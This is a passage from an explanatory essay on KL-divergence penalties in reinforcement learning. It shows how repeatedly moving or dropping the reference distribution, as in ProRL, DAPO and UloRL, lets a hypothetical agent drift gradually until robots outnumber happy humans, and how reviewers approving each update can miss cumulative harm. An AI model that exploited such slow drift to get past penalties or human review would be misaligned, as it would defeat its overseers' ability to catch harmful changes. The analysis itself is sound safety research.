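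But refitting also lowers the penalty on harmful changes if the recent data includes the results of the agent's own actions. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, training multiplied the ratio of high-scoring robots to happy humans by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which brought it to about 15 per billion. If the designers use the resulting distribution as the new reference and train again, the ratio rises by another factor of 7.4.

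| Updates | Robots per happy human |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000000015 |
| 5 | 0.00004 |
| 8 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 7.2 |

After ten updates there are almost as many robots as humans, and after eleven there are seven times as many. The KL divergence of each population from the previous one never exceeds 0.7, but after ten updates the divergence from the original population is about 9.9. In general, n updates with weight β give the same result as one update with weight β/n, if the reward stays the same and training finds the best policy each time. Moving the reference therefore has the same effect as gradually reducing the penalty's weight. As with the stepwise baseline for impact measures, harm already done becomes part of the reference and is no longer penalized.

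Refitting can also make the agent avoid unfamiliar people more. Suppose speakers of a minority language make up 5% of a clinic's patients, and the penalty leads the agent to cut their share of treated patients to 2.5%. If the designers refit Q on the patients the clinic treated, the log Q score for a speaker falls from −3.0 to −3.7, and the agent has more reason to turn the next speaker away. Refitting on everyone who asked for an appointment would avoid this. For the robots, designers would need recent data from somewhere the agent has no influence.

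### Language models that move or drop the reference

Developers of language models already use moving references. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later work, describes ProRL, a 2025 method for training models to reason over long periods. Such training usually stalls after a few hundred steps, because divergence from a fixed reference accumulates until it dominates the objective. ProRL keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. It also resets the optimiser, which uses a running record of past updates to decide the next one.

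*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports similar difficulties. When the team extended one training run, the model's scores on competitive programming problems fell sharply. In other cases, progress levelled off while the KL divergence suddenly rose. The team reset the reference and the optimiser together to stabilise training, so a recovery would not by itself show which reset was responsible.

By the calculation above, ten resets with the full penalty allow as much change as a single run with a tenth of the penalty. Real training stops well short of the best policy at each stage, so the drift is probably slower. Still, a small KL divergence measured after the last reset is weak evidence that the model is close to the original.

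*DAPO* (2025) and *UloRL* (2025) both remove the KL penalty from training. DAPO still limits how much an update gains from changing the probability of each word or word fragment, but it measures that change against the model that produced the latest answers, so its reference also moves. With a limit of 20% per update, a word with a probability of one in a billion could reach about one half after 110 updates.

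The developers of such systems want better reasoning, and they also have a more reliable reward than most, because DAPO checks the model's final answer against a known correct one. This check is seldom wrong, whereas a learned reward can score the worse answer higher. But the check covers only the final answer, and a higher score on programming problems wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at something the reward leaves out.

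Even without the penalty, a model is still limited by its starting point. DAPO trains on a question only if some of the model's sampled answers are right and others are wrong, so questions the model never answers correctly contribute nothing to training. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes much of this limit to the usual KL penalty, arguing that it keeps a model within the reference's support and so caps how much the model can improve. Since language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, this limit is better understood as practical than absolute.

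It solves this with the reversed KL divergence, which penalises a model much more for abandoning old answers than for producing new ones. In the earlier example of a changing population, this penalty was only modest when robots replaced half the people. A designer looking for new mathematical proofs might want that freedom, but one who fears that the reward has left something out probably wouldn't.

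### Fixed anchors and human approval

Designers could keep updating the reference for everyday use but also limit the total distance from the original distribution. If they capped the KL divergence from the original at 1, the changes in the robot example would stop when robots made up about 2% of the population. Making all the sad people happy would take up 0.69 of the allowed divergence, so the cap also limits how much good the agent can do.

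The same cap would stop the hiring agent's offers from following the market during the second year, once average pay had risen by about $1.41. A higher cap would let pay rise further but also let more robots through. Designers could avoid this by anchoring only some features, such as being human, and letting others, such as pay, change freely. But choosing which features to anchor is the same problem as choosing which ones to exempt.

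People could also approve each update before it becomes the new reference. Suppose reviewers look at 100 randomly chosen scenes each time. After six updates in the robot example, they would have only about a 3% chance of seeing a robot. After eight, when robots are about 1.7% of the population, the chance would be about 83%. The reviewers would probably catch the problem, but only about two updates before robots made up nearly half the population. Showing them the scenes whose probability had risen most since the original training would reveal it much sooner.

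Approval protects only against changes that people can recognise as bad. Each new reference also looks much like the last, so reviewers who compare it only with the previous one may approve a long series of small losses. They would do better to compare each proposed reference with the original as well.

### Which relaxation helps with which change?

| Relaxation | A new date | People unlike those in training | A harmful novelty |
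| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support rule | Forbids everything if the date counts as a feature | Allows uncommon treatments above the threshold, but no unprecedented ones | Blocks it if it was absent or very rare in the data |
| Penalty on the model's uncertainty | Adds nothing if the networks agree that the date makes no difference, even when they are wrong | Adds caution only where predictions about these people are unreliable | Deters unpredictable harm, but not harm the agent can predict |
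| Moving reference | Adapts after each update | Adapts if the new data includes them fairly | Lets gradual harm become normal |

For a new date, the best of these approaches is to keep updating the agent's predictions and check them against what happens, as Cao and Bansal's filter does. For unfamiliar people, penalizing uncertainty makes more sense than penalizing rarity, since a patient can be unusual in ways that don't affect the treatment. An uncertainty penalty still gives the agent a reason to prefer patients whose results are easier to predict, so designers would need to prevent the agent from using the penalty to choose between patients.

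A support rule with a fixed reference protects best against a harmful novelty, because no amount of reward can override it. It is also the worst of the three at handling a new date. A designer could therefore update the agent's predictions often but keep a fixed support rule for a few features that should never change. That would allow the new year and forbid the robots, as long as those features included being human.
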